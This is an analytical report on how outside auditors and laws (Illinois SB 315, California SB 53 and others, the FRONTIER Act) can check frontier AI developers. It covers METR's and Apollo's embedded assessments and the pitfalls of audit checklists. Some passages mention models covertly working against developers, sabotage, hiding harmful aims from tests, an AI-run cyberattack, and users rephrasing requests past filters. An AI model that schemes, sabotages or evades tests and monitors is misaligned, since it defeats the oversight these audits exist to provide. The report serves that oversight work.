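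A reviewer can also go beyond a single developer's argument. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Such an assessment can cover risks that a developer left out of its own report, but it needs cooperation from every company involved.

Outsiders sometimes do work that a developer lacks the staff or expertise to do, which the Forum calls supplementation. This work may improve safety, but the developer is the client, and the work is not mainly a check on the developer's claims.

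### Four levels of assurance

The table shows what a reader can conclude from an audit at each of Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What a reader can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly how safe a particular system is, assuming the company's information is right | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline |
| AAL-2 | More about risks across the company, with less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
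| AAL-3 | More again about the company's systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The company did not deceive the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

METR's review of Opus 4 probably belongs at AAL-1, because METR had to accept several of Anthropic's statements without being able to check them. A reader of the review therefore could not rule out that Anthropic deceived METR, though this does not mean that it did.

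Brundage and colleagues add that an audit's conclusions can go out of date within days or weeks, so auditors should list the conditions under which those conclusions hold. Anthropic similarly listed the claims on which its Opus 4.6 assessment of near-future models depended. METR wanted the list to include the claim that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale. Another developer might have weaker safeguards, and so give the model more opportunities for sabotage. An auditor could check a condition like this quite easily, but noticing that it was missing required an understanding of the argument.

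### METR's team inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. The terms soon became contentious. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, permit timely publication, and disclose any limits on access.

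Anthropic announced its arrangement the next day. Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. The main exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models. Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak because evaluators may also work with its competitors, but says it will generally try to share them when they really matter, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

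Other evaluators get less access than METR. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle see more and can publish without approval. METR is the only one in the top tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that was reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, is in the lowest. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after that review.

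Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners that regulators station inside the largest banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. The access may be similar, but a bank cannot choose its examiners or decide which records to withhold from them.

With this access, METR might get close to AAL-2. It no longer has to rely only on documents that Anthropic prepares for it, and it can follow up on things it finds by chance.

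### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do:

- Apollo Research will look for signs that models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and assess whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will carry out two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
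- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training to help find and fix problems.

Transluce's work is largely confirmatory. Goodfire's looks more like supplementation because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish its findings.

Critics objected most strongly to the limits on contact with staff. In September Altman had promised "employee-like access". But Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved, even if the employee contacts Apollo first. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that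 none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. It also said that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

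The dispute over staff contact matters because, as Homewood and colleagues note, employees may tell a reviewer things they have not told senior managers. They are less likely to do so if the company has to know about the conversation first. OpenAI's technical access could still be very useful for testing whether a monitoring system works, which depends less on what staff are willing to say, but it is much less useful for finding out whether managers ignored a warning.

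In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. He accepted that the programme may well satisfy the White House accord, which OpenAI cites as one reason for the assessments.

### Money, staff and the freedom to publish

METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them, according to METR's *Featured Research* page. Individual donors, philanthropic organizations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute fund METR, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. This avoids the direct payments that distorted pollution audits in Gujarat. But METR can't do this work unless companies give it access,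 and Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their evaluators, so either could replace a harsh reviewer with a gentler one.

Anthropic is also arranging for Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, to evaluate and attack its models. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together. Faculty may have the right skills, but Accenture would have a lot to lose from a bad relationship with Anthropic. Some critics compare private evaluators to accounting firms with conflicts of interest, and argue that only state regulation would be adequate.

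The supply of qualified reviewers is small. METR is working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so anything it tends to overlook could go unnoticed at both. An information barrier separates its embedded team at Anthropic from the rest of METR, including researchers on other Anthropic projects. The barrier protects Anthropic's secrets but makes it harder for colleagues to check the team's work.

METR's freedom to publish has grown. Anthropic checked the 2025 review for confidential information and changed nothing. For the two reviews of Opus 4.6, Anthropic had a general right to veto publication, but METR could say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if one never appeared. During the check on the sabotage review, METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model.

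Under the October arrangement, Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings and can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly that a redaction was unjustified, provided it does not reveal the redacted text. Readers would then know that the two disagreed but could not tell who was right.

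## What laws and accords ask an auditor to decide

METR and Anthropic agreed on what METR would assess and what it could publish. If a law requires an audit, legislators decide what the auditor must assess, and a few words in the law can determine whether the auditor needs a checklist, expert judgement or both.

The table shows those words for the main laws, proposals and voluntary agreements. The wording for California and Illinois comes from the statutes. The wording for the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, comes from CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, and the wording for the White House accord comes from AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

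| Instrument | Words that set the question | Compliance or adequacy? | Items or judgement? | Must developers have an audit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | "write, implement, comply with" their own framework | Compliance | Items for dates and documents, judgement for vague promises | No |
| Illinois SB 315, main opinion | "substantially complied"; "material deviations" | Compliance | Items for many duties, judgement for the opinion | Yes, every year from 2028 |
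| Illinois SB 315, controls | "detailed assessment" of "internal controls" | Adequacy of the controls, not of the framework | Mostly judgement | Yes, in the same audit |
| California AB 1405 | "implemented and adhered to internal safety standards and protocols" | Compliance | Depends on how specific the standards are | No, but auditors must register |
| California SB 813 | "expertise in assessing the risks posed by an AI system or model" | A qualification for auditors, closer to adequacy | Judgement | No |
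| FRONTIER Act | "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk" | Adequacy | Judgement | Only if Congress passes it |
| White House accord | "assess safety" | Probably adequacy | Judgement | No, it is voluntary |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | "adequacy" of the framework and "adherence" to it | Both | Both | No, the developer assesses itself |

### California: a duty without an audit

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies most of its duties to "large frontier developers". These are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, security for model weights and the use of outside assessors. The law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that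 a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident.

The law does not set a minimum standard for any of the ten subjects. A developer could comply by describing a very high threshold, or a very limited role for outsiders, and then following its description exactly.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that neither California's law nor New York's similar RAISE Act requires an independent audit. California's attorney general would have to learn of a breach some other way, such as from a whistleblower or a public dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. A developer also must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that misread its own ambiguous framework might well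 qualify for that exception.

### Illinois: substantial compliance

Illinois's SB 315 copies much of California's law and adds an annual audit. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and hire an auditor start a year later, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the audit report to describe whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10 of the Act. If there were "material deviations", the auditor must describe and explain them and recommend any improvements. The Act defines neither phrase. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but nobody has yet written standards for auditing a safety framework. The first few auditors will therefore largely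 decide what "substantially complied" and "material deviations" mean.

Section 10 covers the framework, the reports that developers publish with new models, the summaries of risks from internal use that they regularly send to the state, and false statements. It does not cover the duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours or the protections for whistleblowers, which are in other sections. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues describe the audit as covering the Act's obligations in general, which is broader than the Act's text. An auditor could still catch a late incident report if the developer's framework contained a promise to report on time.

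The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment" of the senior people responsible for them. An auditor can check designation by looking for a name on a document. Empowerment is harder to check, since the auditor would want to know whether that person could delay a release and what happened the last time they tried.

The Illinois audit comes closest to an adequacy review when it assesses whether a developer's controls are good enough to make staff follow the framework. An auditor could find those controls excellent even if the framework sets a threshold far too high, and the Act would not require the report to mention the threshold.

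Cooley expects AI audits to involve verifying that safeguards work. In Illinois, that depends on what the developer has promised. The auditor has to judge effectiveness if the developer promised "effective" safeguards in its framework, but can simply check the test dates if the developer promised only to test the safeguards every quarter. A developer that replaced the first promise with the second would at least have to publish a justification, as it must for any material change to its framework.

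The Act entitles auditors to see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer may require them to read the material on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The state sees less, because the developer sends the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency only a redacted copy of the audit report. The developer publishes the same copy, with a summary, within 30 days of receiving the report.

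### An audit with 38 passes out of 40

Suppose an auditor turns a developer's duties into 40 yes/no items, and the developer passes 38. It fails one because it took 36 days to publish a change to its framework, and the limit was 30. It fails the other because it released a model without first testing whether the model could help with biological weapons, which it had promised in its framework to do for every new model. Staff ran the test six weeks later, and the model was below the threshold.

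The developer passed 95% of the items, which sounds like substantial compliance. But the percentage depends on how the auditor divided up the duties.

| How the auditor writes the items | Passes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One item for each duty | 38 of 40 | 95% |
| Five items for the skipped test: planned, run on time, documented, reviewed, reported at release | 38 of 44 | 86% |
| Three items instead of one for each of ten publication duties that the developer met | 58 of 60 | 97% |

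The developer behaved in exactly the same way in all three rows.

Giving important items more weight still leaves the auditor to make the judgement the score was supposed to replace. If the auditor requires a score of 90% and the skipped test counts as much as *w* ordinary items, the developer scores 38 / (39 + *w*) and passes if *w* is less than about 3.2. To choose *w*, the auditor has to decide how much worse it is to skip a test for biological weapons than to post a document six days late.

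Counting could also rank developers in the wrong order. Another developer that ran every test but posted four documents a few days late would score 90%, lower than the first developer, although most people would trust it more.

To decide whether the skipped test is a material deviation, the auditor needs to know what the test was for and why it didn't happen. The test is meant to show managers what a model can do before the public can use it. The good result six weeks later means the developer probably did no harm, but managers didn't know that when they released the model. Skipping the test to meet a launch date would be more serious than missing it because a new employee misclassified the model as a minor update, but the deviation seems material in either case.

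The late posting might matter. If the change removed the promise to test every model and took effect the day before the release, then the developer released an untested model under a rule that the late posting had hidden from outsiders. The developer could even argue that it had not skipped a required test. An auditor who scored the late posting and the missing test separately would miss the connection between them.

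Accountants have long faced a similar problem. In 1999 the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission warned them not to rely only on a percentage, such as 5%, to decide whether an error in a company's accounts was material. A small error can be material if, for instance, it turns a loss into a profit.

The overall opinion is harder to judge than the skipped test. "Substantially complied" is easier to defend if the developer tested eleven of the twelve models it released that year than if it released only one. Since the Act requires a description, the auditor could write that the developer complied except for one material deviation, which would be more useful to a reader than a bare yes or no.

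The attorney general need not accept the auditor's view of what is material. The Act allows civil penalties for failing to publish a required document or to comply with the framework. Depending on severity, these can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with revenue above $500 million, a first penalty would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, so the company might worry more about a published report of a material deviation.

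### Who may audit in California

California's two newer laws regulate auditors instead of requiring audits. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) defines a "covered AI audit" as one that assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct one.

Registered auditors may not audit their own work or negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. They may not assign anyone who worked for the company on the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months. They must keep their evidence for at least ten years, and the state can remove them from the register for misconduct. Licensed accountants can instead follow their profession's rules on independence and reporting.

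The audit report must cover whether the company followed its internal safety standards, as far as these fall within the audit's scope, and any material gaps in the evidence or access available to the auditor. Illinois requires the auditor to describe only the methodology and the nature of the information reviewed, so readers of an Illinois report might not learn what was missing.

A check of whether a developer followed its framework would probably count as a covered audit, because SB 53 makes following it a legal duty. A review of whether an argument about risk is convincing, like METR's, might not count. If it doesn't, California will place stricter rules on people who check compliance than on people who judge adequacy.

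SB 813 creates a higher tier of auditors, called independent verification organizations, that developers are not required to hire. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), these organizations must have "demonstrated expertise" in assessing the risks of AI systems.

An earlier version of the bill came closer to separating compliance from adequacy. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it covered two kinds of audit, one to verify compliance with state law and one against an "advanced safety standard". The final definition includes only the first. BSA, a software industry group, still called the scheme premature, partly because California did not generally require private companies to have AI audits. That objection to the timing is reasonable, but it would be worse for a state to require audits before deciding who was qualified to do them.

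The main incentive to hire an auditor is a clause that applies when someone claims in a lawsuit that an AI system harmed them. It makes the fact that an audit took place under a recognized standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but says the meaning is unclear. The clause refers to performing an audit, not passing one. A court would presumably want to read the findings, and a report full of unresolved deficiencies could hurt the company that paid for it.

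Governor Gavin Newsom signed both laws on 9 September 2026, and nine days later ordered officials to speed up their implementation. The register should now open in 2027, and the criteria for verification organizations are due by 1 May that year. He also asked for advice by 16 November on placing these organizations inside AI companies and having them verify safety frameworks and risk assessments. Verifying a risk assessment could bring back the question of adequacy, which the legislature had removed.

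### Adequacy in Washington

According to CBS News, the FRONTIER Act would require an independent organization to determine that a developer's safety protocols are rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at acceptable levels.

The word "acceptable" is difficult for an auditor to apply. Even if Congress or an agency defined it as a number, an auditor could not tell from a developer's record whether the developer had met the limit. Suppose the limit were a 1% chance of catastrophe a year. A developer that met it would get through five years without a catastrophe 95% of the time, but one that ran a 10% risk every year would still do so 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The auditor would have to judge the developer's argument and evidence, much as METR does, and two good auditors might disagree.

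Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, with the Democrat Lori Trahan among the original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Obernolte and Franklin took it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). OpenAI supports compulsory audits but has not endorsed the whole bill.

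Its prospects are uncertain. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan support for compulsory safety frameworks, but says divided government makes the scope and timing of any law hard to predict.

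Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, proposed in October that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, write safety standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, independent auditors would verify that developers meet federal safeguards before releasing a model. The auditor would then check compliance, but with rules that the developer did not write. NIST would have to decide most of what counts as adequate when it wrote the standards.

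Illinois will accept compliance with federal rules instead of its own if the federal rules meet several conditions, including a requirement for independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in its Act. State officials would have to decide whether an audit of acceptable risk is equivalent to an audit of substantial compliance.

The White House accord of September 2026 is much vaguer. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it with President Trump, who has encouraged what he calls "self-policing". AP reports that its measures include having internal and external auditors assess safety. Taken literally, that calls for an adequacy review. But unless the companies agree on a standard, each auditor will have to choose one, so favourable reports on two companies could mean different things.

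### Europe's two models

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the only instrument in the table that separates whether a developer's safety framework is adequate from whether the developer has followed it. Developers can sign the code voluntarily to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Those that sign agree to assess both adequacy and adherence at least once a year. This division is sensible, but developers make both assessments themselves. Outside evaluators have a role in testing models, which is different from auditing the company.

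The nearest precedent for a compulsory audit is another EU law, the Digital Services Act. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The first reports came out in late 2024.

Auditors of these platforms reach a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each legal obligation, rather than giving a percentage, and explain each conclusion. If they cannot reach a conclusion, they must give the reason. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion on the platform's legal obligations negative.

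In the invented audit, a reader of such a report would immediately see which two duties the developer had failed. The overall opinion would be less informative, because it would be the same whether the auditor reached a negative conclusion about a late posting, a skipped test or twenty skipped tests. An auditor who wants to be fair to a mostly careful company therefore has a reason to call a real lapse "positive with comments".

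Some of the obligations are as vague as anything in a safety framework. Platforms must adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks to society, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections. The European Commission's rules for these audits partly address this by requiring the platform to tell the auditor which benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. The auditor can then test the platform against those benchmarks and comment on the benchmarks themselves.

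This makes the audit manageable, but the company again sets the standard. A platform might meet its benchmark of removing 90% of reported illegal posts within a day. Whether that is "effective" depends on how many people saw the posts before they were removed and how many illegal posts went unreported. An auditor who tested only the benchmark would be judging compliance instead of adequacy without disclosing it. The comments therefore matter, and an AI audit law that borrowed the system should require auditors to give an opinion on every benchmark.

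### Do private auditors compete to be lenient?

In Illinois and under the Digital Services Act, the company chooses and pays its auditor. Scholl argues in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that a market like this will reward auditors for being fast and cheap.

He was responding to Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification organizations. Under the Fathom proposal, the government would decide what safety outcomes it wants and license private organizations to certify developers against them. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would get some protection from lawsuits. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic have proposed something similar, in which a private regulator could also penalize the companies it oversees.

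Supporters hope that specialists would compete to measure safety better, and that technical findings would be less exposed to political pressure. The office of Sen. McNerney, who wrote SB 813, also argues that California has to act because Washington can't or won't.

Scholl's main counterexample is the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans. If an agency's employee thought a package did not deserve the top rating, the bank could take it to a more compliant competitor. The agencies had government approval too, but any penalty for an undeserved rating would come years later and would not threaten their survival, while refusing the work would lose them customers immediately.

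He also doubts that customers would demand strict auditors. People buying a building don't want it to burn down, but some AI buyers might take a light audit as a sign that the developer concentrates on useful features. Much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people other than the developer and its customers.

The Gujarat experiment supports Scholl on incentives, since auditors there gave false readings when plants chose and paid them. The pressure could be greater in AI because there are few large developers. An auditor with four clients of equal size would lose a quarter of its income if one left.

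Illinois bans auditor payment that depends on the audit's result, as well as financial interests between the auditor and the developer. California would consider similar rules when it designates verification organizations. But neither state prevents a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a lenient one the following year. However, California's final law offers much less protection from lawsuits than Fathom proposed, so a developer there would gain less from an undeserved pass.

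The obvious remedy is to assign auditors at random, as in Gujarat. Scholl objects that this would destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the science. But a regulator can pay auditors a bonus for accuracy, as in Gujarat, without letting companies choose them.

Rechecking is the harder part to copy. A second auditor could check whether an AI developer ran a test before release, but if two auditors disagree about whether a risk is acceptable, the regulator can't tell from the disagreement alone which of them was lenient. Scholl's objection is therefore much stronger against the FRONTIER Act's adequacy audits than against a check of dates and records. A regulator could still have a second team read the same evidence and publish its reasons, which would at least make it harder for the first team to ignore a serious weakness.

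## What carries over from bank examination to AI developers

State and federal examiners already act as second readers for many US banks. They use the same rating scale, have legal access to the same records and see thousands of broadly similar firms. Auditors of AI developers have few of these advantages, and most of the differences make a checklist less useful.

| Feature | Banks and lenders | AI developers | Effect on a checklist for developers |
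|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the requirements | Mostly legislators and agencies | Mostly the developer | Hurts, because the developer can drop or soften an item |
| Firms to compare | Thousands | About a dozen | Hurts, because there is no normal result |
| Repeated events | Thousands of loan files | A few major releases a year, but many logs and tickets | Hurts for releases, helps for records |
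| Knowledge of good practice | Decades of losses and failures | A few years of experience | Hurts, because items may require the wrong thing |
| Access to records | Legal powers | Mostly by agreement | Hurts, because some items have no answer |
| Who examines | Public officials | Auditors the developer chooses and often pays | Favours exact items, which someone else can recheck |
| Speed of change | Usually years | Weeks or months | Hurts, because answers expire |

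### Rules, peers and precedents

Unlike a bank, an AI developer can often remove a question from its examiner's checklist by rewriting its own policies, because even laws that require a developer to follow its framework let it decide most of the contents. A careful developer could use this freedom to write more exact promises than a legislature would, but an auditor can't assume it will.

Supervisors could see that Silicon Valley Bank had far more open findings than similar banks. An auditor who found 31 open problems at an AI developer would have almost nothing to compare them with, because few companies have published safety frameworks, and those few include a chip maker and an online retailer as well as specialist AI companies. Researchers can test whether bank ratings predict failure because many banks have failed, but they can't test which checklist items predict an AI catastrophe because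 none has happened.

Good practice is also much less settled. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, contrasts AI with nuclear power, where risk assessments focus on a limited set of events that could damage the reactor core. For AI-assisted weapons production, he found no past cases to study and no statistics for estimating how often it might happen. He expects that mature risk management could take decades, and recommends that companies publish imperfect commitments early and keep revising them.

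Some evidence has arrived since then. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, note that in August 2025 Anthropic described humans as still closely directing cyberattacks that used its model. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI carried out most of the operation. A few such cases show that a danger is real, but they don't show which precautions are enough.

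A checklist is better kept short, because a long one would turn many untested ideas into requirements. Karnofsky suggests that critics look at how often companies revise their frameworks, and whether they list and eventually resolve the main open questions. An auditor could easily check whether a developer keeps a dated list of these questions, but would need judgement to decide whether the answers are good.

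### Access, independence and speed

An auditor working under a contract may be unable to obtain a document that the developer withholds. Brundage and colleagues propose that if a company refuses access without adequate justification, auditors should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. A checklist could therefore include "access refused" as an answer that counts against the developer, since otherwise a developer could get a better result by withholding a bad record than by disclosing it.

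Accountants' rules of thumb typically treat a client as too important to its auditor when it provides 10% or 15% of the audit firm's annual fees. An auditor whose clients all paid the same amount would need at least seven of them to stay below 15%. Brundage and colleagues think AI auditors may need a higher limit because there are so few leading developers, though other business would help an auditor stay within the usual one.

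Some audit findings go out of date much faster than others. Gomez and colleagues divide audits into three levels: the model, the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), and the company's governance. Findings about models go out of date fastest and findings about governance slowest. Brundage and colleagues would time audits to match, by reviewing governance once or twice a year, reviewing each major release or incident, and using continuous automated monitoring for anything that changes daily.

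The most stable checklist items are often the least informative about danger. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit-reporting company Equifax had documented risk registers and incident procedures, but it left a known software vulnerability unpatched. An auditor who checked only governance could have given it good marks. For a model, the auditor should record with each answer the exact version and settings examined, and the answer should lapse when they change. Otherwise a developer could relax a filter the day after an audit and keep the favourable result.

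### What three clean releases show

A bank examiner can draw a sample of 59 loan files from thousands, but an AI developer may make only three or four major releases a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of one roughly every 110 days. An auditor can therefore check whether every release went through the required tests, with no sampling error.

The result is much weaker evidence about the next release. The table shows how often developers with different failure rates would have a clean record, assuming releases are independent.

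| Clean releases in a row | Skips a required test on 1 release in 3 | Skips one on 1 in 10 | Skips one on 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 73% | 86% |
| 12 | 0.8% | 28% | 54% |
| 59 | Under 0.1% | 0.2% | 4.8% |

A developer that skips a required test on a third of its releases would still have a 30% chance of going a year without skipping one. At one release every 110 days, it would take almost 18 years to collect the 59 releases without a skipped test needed to rule out a 5% failure rate. The early releases would then be almost no evidence of how the current process works.

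Even these figures are too generous, because the next release is not a random draw from the same population as the earlier ones. The model will probably be more capable, and the framework and staff may have changed. A developer might follow its procedures perfectly while every model is well below a dangerous threshold, then abandon them the first time a test result threatens an important launch.

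The auditor should therefore look for releases where following the framework required the company to give something up. Gomez and colleagues suggest, as one control test, identifying documented cases in which the framework halted or materially changed a decision. If there are none, the developer may not have needed to stop anything yet. The auditor could then run a drill, giving the people who approve releases realistic but invented bad test results and recording what they do. A few drills would be a small sample, but they would test a decision that might not come up in ordinary releases for years.

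### Records that come in thousands

Other parts of a developer's work produce enough records for reviewers to use bank examiners' methods. Gomez and colleagues list many of these records, and Homewood and colleagues say a reviewer's evidence could include request tickets, system logs and escalation messages.

| Records | What an auditor could test |
|---|---|
| Logs of access to model weights | Whether each person had a current approval and a good reason |
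| Incident tickets | Whether staff responded on time, found the cause and fixed it |
| Safeguard decisions | Whether filters and human reviewers blocked what they should |
| Code and configuration changes | Whether the right person approved each change |
| Training-data filter logs | Whether the filters removed known kinds of harmful content |

Random sampling works poorly for some of these records. Suppose a developer grants access to its weights 20,000 times a year and one of those grants goes to a thief. A random sample of 59 grants would have a 0.3% chance of including that one. But a computer can compare all 20,000 log entries with the list of approvals. The auditor can then investigate every mismatch, and read a random sample of the approved requests to see whether the reasons were convincing.

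Safeguard decisions need a different approach. Suppose 1 conversation in 100,000 contains a request for help with a weapon, and the filter misses a tenth of these requests. An auditor would have to read about 3 million random conversations to have a 95% chance of finding a single miss. Sending test requests to the filter would take much less work. If it blocked 299 out of 299, the auditor could rule out, with 95% confidence, a miss rate of 1% or more for requests of the kind tested.

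Random tests are good at measuring carelessness, but they can badly understate the risk from a determined attacker because their results apply only to requests of the kind tested. A lender's mistakes are not aimed at the branch with the weakest controls, but someone trying to misuse a model can keep rephrasing a request until one version works, then reuse and share it. To assess that risk, the auditor needs experts who try to break the safeguards.

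### Internal audit at AI developers

An outside auditor who visits once a year will struggle to keep up with so many records. Banks and listed companies usually also have an internal audit team, which checks the company's governance, risk management and controls, and reports to the board instead of to the managers it audits. Gomez and colleagues propose internal audit teams for AI developers too. In 2025, they found little evidence that any outside or internal assurance covered developers' controls as a whole.

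Their method starts with a possible harm. If the harm is a catastrophic cyberattack by outsiders using a model, the team would trace how the attack could happen and identify the controls along the way, such as capability tests, filters, monitoring, incident response and the decision to release. It would then prioritize the areas where the most risk remains. Their sample plan allots 100 days to auditing tests of cyber abilities, 100 to filters and 80 to incident response.

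The sample finding is realistic. In it, a developer's incident logs keep too little of the conversation for a proper investigation, because the system deletes the rest first. The auditors rate this as a medium risk and recommend keeping flagged sessions longer, for example for 90 days. The finding also names an owner and a date for the fix.

An internal team can see sensitive material without it leaving the company, and can learn how staff really work. But outsiders may reasonably doubt that a company can audit itself impartially. Staff who move into the team from safety work may also audit controls they helped design, unless the company requires a waiting period.

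Gomez and colleagues favour keeping a chief audit executive inside the company who can bring in outside specialists. The specialists would add expertise, but this arrangement would not replace an independent audit, because the company would still employ the executive. An outside auditor could read the internal team's reports and working papers, as CFPB examiners do, and also repeat some of the tests. If the results match, the auditor could rely more on the team's work.

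### A combined examination, step by step

Nobody has published or tried the following examination as a whole. It combines proposals for auditing AI developers with inferences from bank supervision.

| Step | Published proposal | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope based on risk | Tracing paths to harm (Gomez and colleagues); covering the whole company (Brundage and colleagues) | Adding one area at random |
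| 2. Short core checklist | Turning promises into controls (Homewood and colleagues) | The same items for every developer, with no total score |
| 3. Sampled records | Testing random controls (Homewood and colleagues) and random logs (Brundage and colleagues) | Sample sizes, and computer checks of complete logs |
| 4. Expert review of key judgements | Auditors choose their own methods (Brundage and colleagues) | How to pick the judgements, and separate written opinions |
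| 5. Rating with reasons | Reasons and a stated level of assurance (Brundage and colleagues) | Separate ratings for compliance and adequacy |
| 6. Dated corrective actions | Owners and due dates (Gomez and colleagues); delayed releases (Homewood and colleagues) | Retesting before closing a serious finding |

The auditor first lists all the developer's important models, including unreleased ones and versions made for particular customers. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of the flagship product can be accurate but miss a riskier system elsewhere in the company. The auditor then concentrates on the controls meant to prevent those models from causing serious harm. Also reviewing one randomly chosen area each year would give some protection if the auditor has misjudged the risks.

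The core checklist might have about 20 items. One could be whether the deployed model is the one that passed the safety tests, which an auditor can check by comparing digital fingerprints of the two files. Others could cover whether each required test finished before release and whether the developer met its publication deadlines. The auditor should explain every "no", "not applicable" and "could not determine".

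The auditor needs a complete list of records to sample from. If the developer closed 900 incident tickets, the auditor might read all those labelled serious and a random 59 of the rest. The tickets labelled serious are the most likely to reveal a dangerous weakness, and the random ones would show whether staff had been labelling serious incidents as minor.

The expert reviewers should pick three or four of the developer's judgements that, if wrong, would overturn its conclusion about risk, such as that its tests drew out a model's full ability in biology, or that a model could not hide harmful aims from those tests. Two reviewers would write down their views separately before discussing them. The developer could correct factual errors in the draft and have its objections recorded, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, but could not change the conclusions.

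The audit report would give one rating for compliance and another for adequacy, with a written description of each level, as in the bank systems. A developer that faithfully followed a weak framework might get a 2 for compliance and a 4 for adequacy. The auditor would also state what evidence was missing and which models the ratings cover.

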